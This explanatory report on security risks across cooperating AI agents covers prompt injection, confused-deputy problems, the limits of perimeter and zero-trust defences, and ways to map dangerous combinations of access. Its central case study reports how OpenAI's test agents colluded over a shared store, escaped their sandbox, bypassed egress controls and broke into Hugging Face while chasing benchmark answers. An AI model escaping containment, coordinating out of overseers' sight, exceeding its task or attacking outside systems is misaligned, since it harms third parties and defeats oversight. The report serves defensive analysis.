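# Combined security risks across AI agents, why perimeter defences miss them, and how to monitor for them

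## Agents, credentials, injection and the idea of a perimeter

An AI agent is a large language model run in a loop: it reads inputs, calls outside software and acts with some independence. A chatbot hands its text to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent's text can move money or delete a file before anyone has read it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent by what it does: it takes in inputs from its environment, keeps state over several turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools or through messages to other agents. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page of the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, adds that such systems work under limited human supervision. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the term US federal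 agencies now use for AI.)

A leaked key, a planted sentence in a document and an odd-looking customer record might each rate as minor in an audit, but an agent that can reach all three can combine them into one serious compromise and pass the result on to other agents. The harm can also affect outsiders. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* lists Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, among the victims of AI laboratories' agents in 2026, and says that none of the companies on its list was training or evaluating such an agent when the incident reached it.

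### One refund, step by step

An imaginary online shop has a support agent that handles refunds. A customer writes that her parcel arrived broken and asks for her money back.

1. The email arrives. Anyone who has the shop's address can send one. The program around the model, which developers call the harness, copies the email into the model's context window, the block of text from which the model works. The shop's own instructions and a list of available tools already sit there.
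2. The model writes out a request to look up the customer's account. This is a tool call: one request by an agent to outside software. The harness carries it out and attaches a credential, a secret such as a password, key or token that proves the right to use a service. The database checks the credential and returns the record.
3. The record goes into the context window as well. It may hold staff notes, and it may hold things the customer wrote months ago, so text from outside can also come in by way of the shop's own database.
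4. The model compares the complaint with the refund rules and writes a second tool call, this time to the payment service, naming an account and an amount. The harness attaches another credential, and the payment service pays.
5. A third tool call sends the customer a reply, and with it whatever the model has put in the text.

David Mytton, chief executive of the security vendor Arcjet, uses a similar support agent as an example in a column for SC Media and points out that its work spans multiple requests. A control that inspects each request separately can therefore check all five and find nothing wrong.

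The credentials in steps 2 and 4 prove less than people tend to assume. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that a static API key (a fixed secret for calling a service) proves no identity, because anyone who holds it can make the call. The same is true of a bearer token. Such keys also tend to give access to a whole service when the agent needs only a small part of it. Many people also give an agent their own login, after which nobody can tell the agent's actions from theirs. In the refund task, a valid key establishes that the shop's agent may order payments, but not whose words led to this payment.

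### Why a model has no firm line between instructions and data

The shop's instructions and the customer's email end up in the same context window, and the model processes both as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that the model only predicts the next token and has no separate categories for "data" and "instruction". In his example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it. The model may treat that line as if the recruiter had written it.

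This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needs no account or stolen password. In the shop's case, an email address is enough, because step 1 routinely delivers the text to the model.

Web developers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, where a site pasted a visitor's text into a database command and the database ran it as part of the command. Parameterised queries solved this by fixing the command's structure first and inserting the visitor's text afterwards, where the database can only treat it as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this solution does not work for prompt injection. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell a command from a value, but natural language has no grammar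 that allows this, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The paper concludes that any separation between instructions and data has to come from outside the model.

David C says only that injection may never be fully mitigated. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and offers a mathematical proof. Current models turn instructions and data into vectors in one shared space, and the paper concludes that perfect prevention of injection is impossible without some enforced separation. The proof doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed, and it doesn't rule out perfect prevention in a different architecture. For someone running a support agent this year, the two positions mean about the same thing, which is that some risk remains after every filter and every round of training.

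Developers mark outside text to distinguish it from other text, but sources differ on how much this helps. Help Net Security's *Engineering trust* (2026), by a security lead for Fitbit's health coach, recommends separating system, user and third-party text because instruction-tuned models understand the distinction. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful practice but says they create no hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes most current approaches as best-effort heuristics and reports that attackers have bypassed models fine-tuned to respect such separators. The sources disagree less than they appear to, since *Engineering trust* claims only that marking "may prevent" manipulation. An assessor can assume that marking makes attacks less likely, but should also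 ask what the agent could do when the marking fails.

In the refund task, "Please refund me" is itself an instruction inside untrusted data, and acting on it is the agent's job. An agent that had to ignore every instruction in an email would be useless. A finer policy has to pick out the instructions inside the data and then decide which of them the agent should follow, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes, but nobody has a general method for doing this.

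### The confused deputy

Trusted programs were working for the wrong person long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there collected usage statistics, and the operators gave it permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record them. That directory also held the company's billing file. The compiler let each user name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

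The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. Hardy explains that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the operators and the user, and had no way to indicate which one it was relying on for a given write. Anyone reviewing an agent deployment should also keep in mind his observation that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong later, when somebody else granted the compiler an extra permission.

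His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would have had to hand over a capability for the debugging file, and could not have handed over one for the billing file because they didn't have one.

The support agent is in the compiler's position. It holds the shop's payment key, while the person who wrote the email holds no credentials. If text in the email determines where the refund goes, a stranger has used the shop's authority. David C argues that a model is worse than Hardy's compiler because it is an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers could rewrite the compiler so that it presented the right capability for each write, but an agent chooses which authority to use, and for what, based on the same context window that contains the stranger's text. Capabilities still limit what authority the agent has, but they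 can't ensure that it uses that authority well.

That suggests giving it fewer options. David C reports a rule from an exchange between the developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the support agent, having read the customer's email, could view her account and file the refund request that she could have filed herself, but it could not pay the refund. The agent would then be less useful to the shop, which probably bought it to pay refunds without staff. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* treats this tension as inseparable from usefulness for any agent with what Willison calls the lethal trifecta (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outside).

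A confused deputy problem can also occur without an attacker. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a developer describes testing an assistant that was supposed to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent skipped the request and went directly to the system that grants permissions. If it had been using a shared administrator account, as such assistants often do, the grant would have looked legitimate, and the log would have recorded the service account but not who had asked.

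NIST warns that people who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's steps learn to click "allow" without reading. Its later guidance combines several controls. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, stopping a confused deputy takes explicit delegation, minimal privileges, a policy kept separate from the agent's own decisions, and fixed rules for granting or denying access.

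### What a perimeter assumes

A perimeter defence is a control at the boundary of a network or application, such as a firewall, a gateway or a login page. It rests on a few mostly unstated assumptions: that there is an inside and an outside, that things inside deserve more trust, that traffic crosses the boundary at known points, and that bad traffic looks different enough from good traffic for a device at the crossing to recognise it. Much of that recognition is pattern-based detection, which uses rules or a trained classifier to flag inputs or events that resemble known bad examples.

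Security engineers stopped assuming that everything inside a network could be trusted well before agents arrived. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the standard NIST text, observes that a modern organisation with cloud services and remote staff has no single perimeter to defend, and that an attacker who gets through one can move freely behind it. It calls the area behind any checkpoint an implicit trust zone and compares it to an airport terminal, where everyone who has passed security is treated as trusted. Zero trust shrinks this zone. The organisation assumes its network is already compromised and does not trust a request because it comes from company premises. It judges each request for a resource by who is asking, from what device and with what need, and access to one resource does not automatically bring access to another.

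So a vendor's claim that agents have dissolved the perimeter is only partly new. But agents do strain both the other assumptions and zero trust.

The customer's email enters through the mail gateway, which is right to let it in as an ordinary email. Its effect appears three steps later at the payment service, as a request from the shop's own software, so nothing hostile crosses a boundary there. In SC Media, Mytton describes how each familiar control falls short: a firewall can't judge whether an agent should have combined two pieces of customer data, and an identity system can't judge whether a tool's result belongs in the model's context.

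Trying to recognise malicious input works little better. Web application firewalls rely on static signatures, which are ineffective against attacks in natural language, according to Help Net Security. David C also warns against deny-lists, because an attacker can endlessly rephrase a blocked sentence. In tests, attackers who adapt to a filter have beaten even trained classifiers. David C still wants operators to log tool calls, because an attacker usually needs several tries and the failed ones leave traces.

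Zero trust applies at step 4, where the payment service checks that the requester is authentic and has permission to act. The agent passes on both counts. Nothing checks the email that steered the agent, because the email is not a requester. Rose and colleagues allow a policy to weigh departures from normal behaviour, which might catch a refund of fifty times the usual size but would not catch one of ordinary size to the wrong person. They also exclude anonymous public and consumer-facing processes from their principles, because an organisation cannot impose its policies on its customers. A support inbox is such a process. NIST's project on agent identity will apply the zero trust guidance but, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, does not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources.

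Zero trust is still useful for agents, because an agent that can reach only one customer's record and pay only small sums does limited damage when someone hijacks it. But zero trust checks give no assurance about why the agent made a request.

### "Emergent" and "systemic" as things one can test

Writers on agent security use both words loosely. Chu calls an attack emergent when authorised actions cause harm in combination but no single action does. This definition is nearly usable, but it covers only attacks, and the Biometric Update case shows that an eager agent can do harm unprompted. In this report, harm is emergent if it appears in the combination of components but not in any component examined alone.

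To apply it, an assessor lists the components (messages, records, permissions, tool calls), fixes the check that each one gets, runs each check in isolation, and only then looks at the whole. Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent about a delivery and mistypes the order number, so that it matches a stranger's order. The email passes because it is an ordinary question. The lookup passes because the agent is allowed to look up any order and does so routinely. The reply passes because it politely gives a genuine customer a delivery address. But the address is the stranger's, which the assessor can discover only by comparing the owner of the record with the recipient of the reply, so the harm is emergent. An email that openly orders the agent to pay out may cost the shop far more, but that harm is not emergent, because a person reading the email by itself would spot the problem.

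Whether a harm counts as emergent depends on which checks are applied to its parts. If the shop's mail system compared record owners with recipients before sending, the reply alone would fail that check, and the same leak would no longer count as emergent. Anyone who calls a harm emergent should therefore say which checks the parts passed. Otherwise the claim can't be disproved, and it doesn't show defenders what to fix.

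Systemic risk is the risk that one failure spreads through shared links or shared weaknesses to much of a system. To test for it, the assessor assumes that one named component has failed, counts how many others fail as a result, then removes a link on paper and counts again. The assessor has to decide beforehand what share of the system counts as "much". Chu gives the example of a compromised sub-agent that exploits the trust between peers until it controls a whole network of agents. A shared weakness can cause widespread failures even when agents exchange no messages. If forty shops run the same model, the same attack wording may work on all of them.

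A harm can be emergent or systemic without being both. The misdirected address is emergent but affects only one customer. A single key that forty agents share is a systemic risk but not an emergent one, because an audit of that key alone would find the fault.

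## A worked case: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. No person directed them. The incident involved both kinds of harm defined above. Many of the agents' steps passed the checks applied to them, and one shared service let a single agent's discovery reach hundreds of others.

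The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards of its public products to measure the most its models could do. The two models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent model for internal research, which drove most of the activity. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks made most of the attempts to find another way to pass.

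### Dates and figures

Accounts of the intrusion differ on when it started (8, 9 or 11 July) and how long it lasted (from two and a half days to more than four), mostly because they date different events. Agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, according to OpenAI's table. Hugging Face's reconstruction runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), but the first stage it covers took place on other companies' machines. Agents first got data out of a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The last recovered action came 2.4 days later, which fits Hugging Face's own figure of "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure", quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*.

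Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Not all the actions were against Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 4,914 actions across 9 and 10 July, before the agents had got in, and 7,677 on 11 July, the busiest day.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI reading what the agents had written to one another, as part of an investigation for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. These were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. The investigators warn that their data lack a small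 part of the communication and that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Hugging Face could not see this traffic during the attack, and its timeline refers to "the agent" in the singular.

### Warnings inside OpenAI, May to early July

Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated software environment. Some test and training runs had no internet access. Agents still had to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal copy of Artifactory, a store for software packages, and gave many agents the same credential for it.

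On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not get, so it left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own, and within weeks they were using the store as a message board. The agents exploited no flaw to do this, since the store checked for a valid credential and they had one. The store also had no good way to tell the agents apart, because so many used the same credential.

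OpenAI's staff saw parts of the activity. Around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using the board, along with some forbidden internet access. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the store. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board and as a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store offline, and responders investigating on 5 July found the administrator-level compromise.

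The responders rebuilt the store, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaw and reported it to the manufacturer. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet appreciate the message board's significance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. The responders had treated the episode as a compromised server, and the agents still had the habit of pooling what they found when testing resumed.

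### Out of the test environment, 8 to 10 July

On 8 July, agents set up new message boards in the rebuilt store. According to Wijk and colleagues, posting on the main board required only the minimal permissions an agent needs to install a package, so the store's permission rules again allowed it.

The next day an agent tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped it. The agent then exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package store to make the store connect on its behalf. The controls had to let the store fetch packages from outside for it to work, so at the network's edge the connection looked like the trusted store's normal traffic.

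Agents then took over a code-testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running on the public internet. The application required no login and was designed to run code that people submitted, so hardly any controls protected it. Modal says its own platform and isolation were not breached. The agents used the application as their base outside OpenAI, and to Hugging Face it would have looked like one more outside machine sending requests to a public site.

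The agents also needed accounts at Hugging Face. On 10 July one of them found 14 working access tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face, checked that they allowed write access, and posted them on the message board. Anyone using the tokens would pass a login check as one of the 14 users they belonged to.

### Into Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July

Hugging Face lets its users publish datasets, and its workers (machines that process jobs in the background) open the files so that visitors can preview the first rows. Early on 11 July, an agent published a dataset built so that the worker returned some of its own settings, including secrets. The agent had a valid token, and uploading a dataset and requesting a preview are ordinary actions on the site, so the login check had nothing unusual to detect.

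Elastic, which sells detection software, notes in a post on the breach that a list of approved addresses had blocked earlier attempts to make the worker contact a system it should not reach. The agents then turned to files on the worker itself, which the list did not cover. The worker used its own access on behalf of agents that had none, as Hardy's compiler did for its user.

Eleven and a half hours later, agents used a second weakness in the same dataset loader to run commands on one worker, and eventually on 41. Instructions and results travelled through a public dataset on Hugging Face, so monitoring the workers' connections would have shown Hugging Face's machines connecting to Hugging Face's own site.

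The workers ran under Kubernetes, software that distributes programs over many machines and controls what each program may do. Kubernetes refused some requests, and one agent that obtained a machine's temporary credentials could read only about that machine. Another agent's worker was allowed to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to the clusters (groups of machines under common control). With that secret, the agent could list everything in one cluster, as an administrator would. These requests carried genuine credentials of the platform's own services, so Kubernetes granted what those credentials allowed. According to OpenAI, the agents went from one worker to administrative access in several clusters in under 13 hours.

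Hugging Face kept its source code behind a VPN, a private network that an outside machine can join only with a key. Late on 12 July, agents used one such key, which was among the secrets in the clusters, to enrol the machine at Modal. The network protection around the code then no longer blocked that machine. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and proposed a change to one repository, but the change never reached a release.

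Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets whose names and files suggest a connection to the benchmarks. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face first described these datasets as answer keys and later softened the wording. This may be why some retellings still say that the agents obtained the solutions.

### How the parts combined

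At 05:04 on 11 July, 26 minutes after the first worker disclosed its secrets, the stolen credentials were on the message board. A separate evaluation run later picked up one of them and used it. Anyone reviewing that run alone would have found an agent with a working credential and no sign of a theft, because another agent had stolen it in a different run. Without the message board, the 14 user tokens and the production secrets would have helped only the agents that found them.

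The credentials were also used on different systems from the ones that had leaked them. User tokens from a public dataset gave access to an upload service, and a key from a cluster's secrets gave access to the VPN. In each case, the use was not visible from the system that had leaked the credential. Short-lived tokens would have limited the damage, because an expired token does not work on any system.

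Without being told, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might well host the datasets behind the test, because it hosts so many. An agent in a training run had already reasoned this way on 13 May and searched the site for a missing file. Hugging Face had no way to observe this reasoning. OpenAI's models write out their reasoning before they act, so OpenAI could have observed it, but at the time the company concentrated its monitoring of that reasoning on internal coding work.

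The agents' motive is disputed. Hugging Face believes they came to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI likewise describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues interpret the agents' messages differently. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the secret string that proves a task solved. They held back from submitting it because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so if they are right, the agents attacked because of a mistaken belief about the test. An assessor ranking Hugging Face's data by sensitivity would probably not have put benchmark files first.

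Only part of the intrusion meets the earlier test for emergent harm. A dataset loader that can run an uploader's code is a fault on its own, and so is a public application that runs code without a login. The emergent part consists of actions that each control reasonably allowed, such as the upload, the use of a valid token and the enrolment with a valid key.

### Noticing, containing and reconstructing the intrusion

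Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a language model sorts the company's security alerts, and correlating several signals revealed the attack. The company does not give the hour of detection. The alert seems to have been given too low a priority. Drawing on a briefing he hosted, Evron reports in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team* that systems raised alerts at the wrong level of criticality. The training site TryHackMe says in its retelling that the alert failed to page the on-call team, which delayed the response. The break-in happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

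The ratings were low partly because the early reconnaissance consisted of weak probes that each fell below the threshold for escalation, writes Rob T. Lee on the site of the training organisation SANS. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed. Evron adds that legitimate use of an agent platform resembles an attack. Hugging Face's customers run automated jobs and upload odd files all day.

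OpenAI took longer. Its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, six days after the last recovered action at Hugging Face, and that alert was about other agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside account. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials replaced, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, according to a timeline Willison built from an OpenAI conference talk. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the network name of OpenAI's package store, but the companies needed both sets of findings to identify the source.

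Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses in its loader, revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt compromised machines, which according to Lee made up about a third of its infrastructure. OpenAI halted the evaluation on 19 July. Over the following days, it cut the research environment's outside connections and shut down the family of research models involved.

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack by matching its own platform logs against logs it had retrieved from the agents' base at Modal while stopping the intrusion. Without the Modal logs, the timeline would have been much less detailed, because much of what the agents sent was encrypted. The count of 17,600 actions includes only those the company could recover, so the true total is probably higher.

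Three things slowed the analysts. First, the leading commercial models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and says it then did in hours what would usually take days. Second, the agents had scattered invented output and fragments of reasoning through the logs. Third, some benchmark code looked just like real rootkits (hidden tools for keeping control of a machine), which is why Hugging Face rebuilt so much instead of checking each machine.

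### An isolation failure or an AI failure?

Many security engineers see little new in the attack. A commenter on Hugging Face's site writes that it used only techniques that professional testers have already carried out by hand, and a columnist in SC Media says that it needed no new class of vulnerability. Much of the record supports them. Agents that were supposed to be isolated shared a writable store, staff let a suspicious run continue, tokens were publicly exposed, and a worker that handled strangers' files could read a powerful secret. OpenAI acknowledges that such agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988, and asks why nobody is bringing charges against OpenAI.

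Elastic makes the most detailed case that existing tools suffice for many stages of the attack. For each kind of behaviour in the campaign, it names existing product rules meant to detect it, such as a worker starting a command shell, a process collecting credentials, or a service account suddenly reading many secrets. This is a vendor's claim about its own products, made after the event. Elastic disclaims complete coverage, worked from public descriptions, and replayed the attack with mock data, so nobody has shown that the rules would have fired on Hugging Face's machines.

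To detect the initial break-in, Elastic relies on rules that detect when a worker starts an unexpected program, but the first leak did not involve one. By the time a worker ran a command, the agents had held production credentials for about eleven hours. Hugging Face already had plenty of alerts but had rated them too low, and additional rules might have made the important ones harder to find. Elastic recognises this problem, since it also recommends using a language model to sort the alerts.

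OpenAI also makes retrospective claims, which deserve the same caution. It says that the reasoning monitor it now runs would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It also says that, in preliminary tests, its coding product's instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than one per cent of the original rate. METR's investigators did not check OpenAI's report.

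Those who see the incident as an AI failure point to what the agents did with the openings. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. One agent acted as coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Others risked failing their own task by running experiments so that the group could learn from the results. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some of this behaviour, and that probing of off-limits systems became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot".

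The agents' persistence mattered more than their speed, which was less remarkable than some accounts suggest. On the busiest day, the recovered actions averaged one every eleven seconds, and a simple script can go much faster. Most of the actions led nowhere, as the SC Media columnist observes. A human attacker has to decide how long to pursue a weak lead, but hundreds of agents could pursue all of them and tell one another which had worked.

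OpenAI's repair in early July comes close to testing the ordinary reading. Responders found a compromised server, fixed the flaw, withdrew the shared credential and put the rebuilt store online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. This was still an isolation failure, but patching could not fix it while agents could write to a shared service with internet access. After 20 July, OpenAI removed the store from that environment.

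## Finding dangerous combinations of access and information

The agents that broke into Hugging Face used tokens from a public dataset, then a secret that a worker could read, then a VPN key stored in a cluster. A reviewer could have found each fault separately, but only a map of the access each one gave would have shown what an attacker could reach by combining them. An organisation can map its own agents' access this way before anyone attacks them. It also needs a second method to find facts that become sensitive only when combined, because such a leak can happen while every agent stays within its permissions.

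### Drawing the map

The map has one entry per agent, with four lists: the inputs the agent reads, the data it can reach, the credentials it holds, and its outlets, meaning every way it can send something outside or change something there. The assessor marks an input as untrusted if a stranger can write to it, and data as sensitive if disclosing it would do harm.

Assessors can easily miss places other than databases where agents handle data. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) sorts all such places into six groups that can serve as a checklist: databases, loose files, searchable document collections, tools and outside services, the agent's memory, and messages between agents. Memory and messages also carry data elsewhere, so they matter again when the assessor draws connections. Loose files usually have no access rules of their own, so an agent that can open a payroll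 spreadsheet can read every row, even if its task needs only one.

Outlets are easy to undercount. A tool that fetches a web page, loads an image or offers the user a link can carry stolen data out in the URL. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines research agents that read a company's private documents and also search the web. Someone who sees only the searches can piece together private facts, even when each search looks innocuous. A search tool is therefore an outlet as well as an input.

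The assessor then draws an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first agent's output can reach the second, whether by message, shared folder, support ticket or database row. If one agent asks another a question and gets an answer, that makes two arrows. The assessor also draws an arrow where one agent can read a credential that opens another agent's data.

On the finished map, the assessor checks each outlet to see whether both untrusted input and sensitive data can reach it. This is safer than looking only for routes that start at untrusted input, pass through sensitive data and end at an outlet, because some dangerous arrangements don't form a single line. For example, one agent may pass a stranger's text, and another may pass customer records, to a third agent that sends mail. No path runs through all three agents, but the third still receives both the text and the records.

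The map needs to mark secret data and untrusted data separately. *ACaM* (2026) presents a tool that does this, working out each agent's inputs, secrets and outlets from its program code. On a single scale of secrecy, a stranger's text would get the lowest grade, "public". If an agent mixed that text with a password and the tool kept only the higher grade, the result would be marked "secret", and the record would no longer show that it contained untrusted text. The tool also marks each field of a shared record separately, because one field may hold a password and another a harmless setting.

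### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model) and a means of external communication that could carry data out. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into fetching private data and sending it to them. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch, say, 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web application security.

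A single tool can have all three capabilities. In Willison's example, a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub could read public issues (which anyone can file), read private code, and publish proposed changes. Listing this connector only as "GitHub access" would have hidden the problem, so the assessor has to list what each function of a tool can do.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's trifecta and on a similar policy for the Chromium browser. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

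- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three, and cannot start a new session with an empty context window, should not run unsupervised. A person has to approve its actions, or some other reliable check has to validate them.

Meta's rule is broader than Willison's because it also covers the actions an agent can take. The refund agent described earlier breaks both rules. If the shop stopped it from replying to customers, it could hardly leak their data, which is Willison's concern. But it could still pay a stranger, so it would still break Meta's rule.

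Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary Email-Bot that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. Its designers can let it read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. They can let it read any mail but keep it away from real private data, for instance by running it in a test environment. Or they can let it read any mail and private data, but only let it send messages to trusted recipients or send drafts that a person has checked. The first option can still expose the bot to untrusted text, since a friend can forward a stranger's message or lose control of an account.

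An agent may also change its configuration during a session. For example, it might research something on the open web and then turn to internal systems, provided it first loses the ability to communicate. This switch has to be one-way, because an agent that regained its connection would have text from the web, private data and an outlet in the same session.

Meta claims that following the rule reduces the severity of the risk "deterministically", meaning that the protection does not depend on how the model behaves. That is true when software removes a capability outright, but less true when the agent keeps the third property and a person approves each use. Meta cautions that users may confirm a warning without reading it. The rule also does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

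### Three agents that pass one at a time

Both rules apply to a single agent, so dividing the work among several agents can satisfy them formally without removing the risk. For example, a company might have three agents. Agent A reads outside mail and posts a note about each message on an internal board. Agent B reads the board, looks up the relevant customers in a database and writes a summary. Agent C reads B's summaries and sends mail. In the table, an outlet is something that reaches beyond the company's own data stores, and an agent's posts to the others count as arrows.

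| Agent | What it reads | Declared properties | Properties after inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Outside mail | Untrusted input | Untrusted input |
| B | The board, the customer database | Sensitive data | Untrusted input, sensitive data |
| C | B's summaries | Outlet | Untrusted input, sensitive data, outlet |

Each agent has one property when judged on its declared inputs, so it passes easily. The board and the summaries count as internal, so nobody marks them as untrusted.

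To apply inheritance, the assessor copies the marks along the arrows. A's notes may repeat what a stranger wrote, so B inherits untrusted input. B's summaries may contain both the stranger's words and customer records, so C inherits both. The assessor repeats this until there are no new marks to copy, which also covers agents that write to each other in a loop. C now has all three properties and fails. Under a strict reading of Meta's rule, B fails too, because posting a summary changes state.

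No agent has exceeded its permissions. A sentence from a stranger can pass from the mail to the board and influence which records B includes. C can then send those records out in a message. Records can also leak this way without an attacker, if B includes more than the recipient should see and C sends it.

The company can break the route in several places. It could let A post only an order number and a category from a fixed list, so the sender's wording never reaches the board. It could also remove personal details from B's summaries, or restrict C to known recipients. The first option protects B as well as C, but B loses whatever the customer explained in her own words. Restricting C's recipients is a minor limitation if C only writes to colleagues, but a serious one if its job is to answer the public.

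### Searching a larger system

Suppose a company runs 24 agents, of which 10 read untrusted input, 8 reach sensitive data and 6 have outlets. There are 10 × 8 × 6 = 480 ways to pick one of each. That is too many to review by hand, but the company doesn't need to review them all, because a combination matters only if arrows lead from both the first and second agents to the third, directly or through other agents.

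Suppose four of the six outlet agents receive nothing from any other agent. The fifth receives material from three agents with untrusted input and two with sensitive data, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 combinations. The sixth receives material from two agents with untrusted input and one with sensitive data, which gives 2 × 1 = 2. The eight remaining combinations all end at these two outlet agents. A program can find them quickly by following the arrows backwards from each outlet, and the company could block all eight by controlling what the two agents send.

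A single shared store can undo this. If all 24 agents can read and write one message board, every agent is connected to every other and all 480 combinations matter. When a search finds a very large number of routes, the assessor should first look for such a store, because removing or dividing it may eliminate most of the routes.

The search finds possible attack routes, but an attack may still fail along them. In the three-agent example, A might lose a planted instruction when paraphrasing, or B might ignore it. Some tools try to discard routes that could never carry an attack. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes one that builds a graph from an agent program's code and lists each agent's prompts, models, tools, memory and connected agents. The tool reports a risk only if a prompt can influence an agent's context, the program allows that agent to call a sensitive tool, and the influenced context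 can end up in the details of the call. Because it follows data through several agents, it can report a route like the one from A to C.

### When harmless facts identify someone

An access map shows which data can reach which outlet, but it classifies each piece of data separately as sensitive or harmless, so it misses facts that become sensitive only when someone combines them. Database designers have long known two forms of this problem: aggregation, where a collection of facts is more sensitive than any fact in it, and inference, where someone uses facts the database released to deduce one it didn't.

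A hypothetical firm of 3,000 people wants to protect the identity of an employee who complained anonymously. Three agents answer questions about staff matters. One reveals the complainant's department, which has 1 in 20 of the staff, or 150 people. Another reveals their city, where 1 in 10 of the staff work, or 300 people. The third reveals their start year, which 1 in 15 share, or 200 people. A rule against any answer that narrows the field to fewer than 100 people would allow all three.

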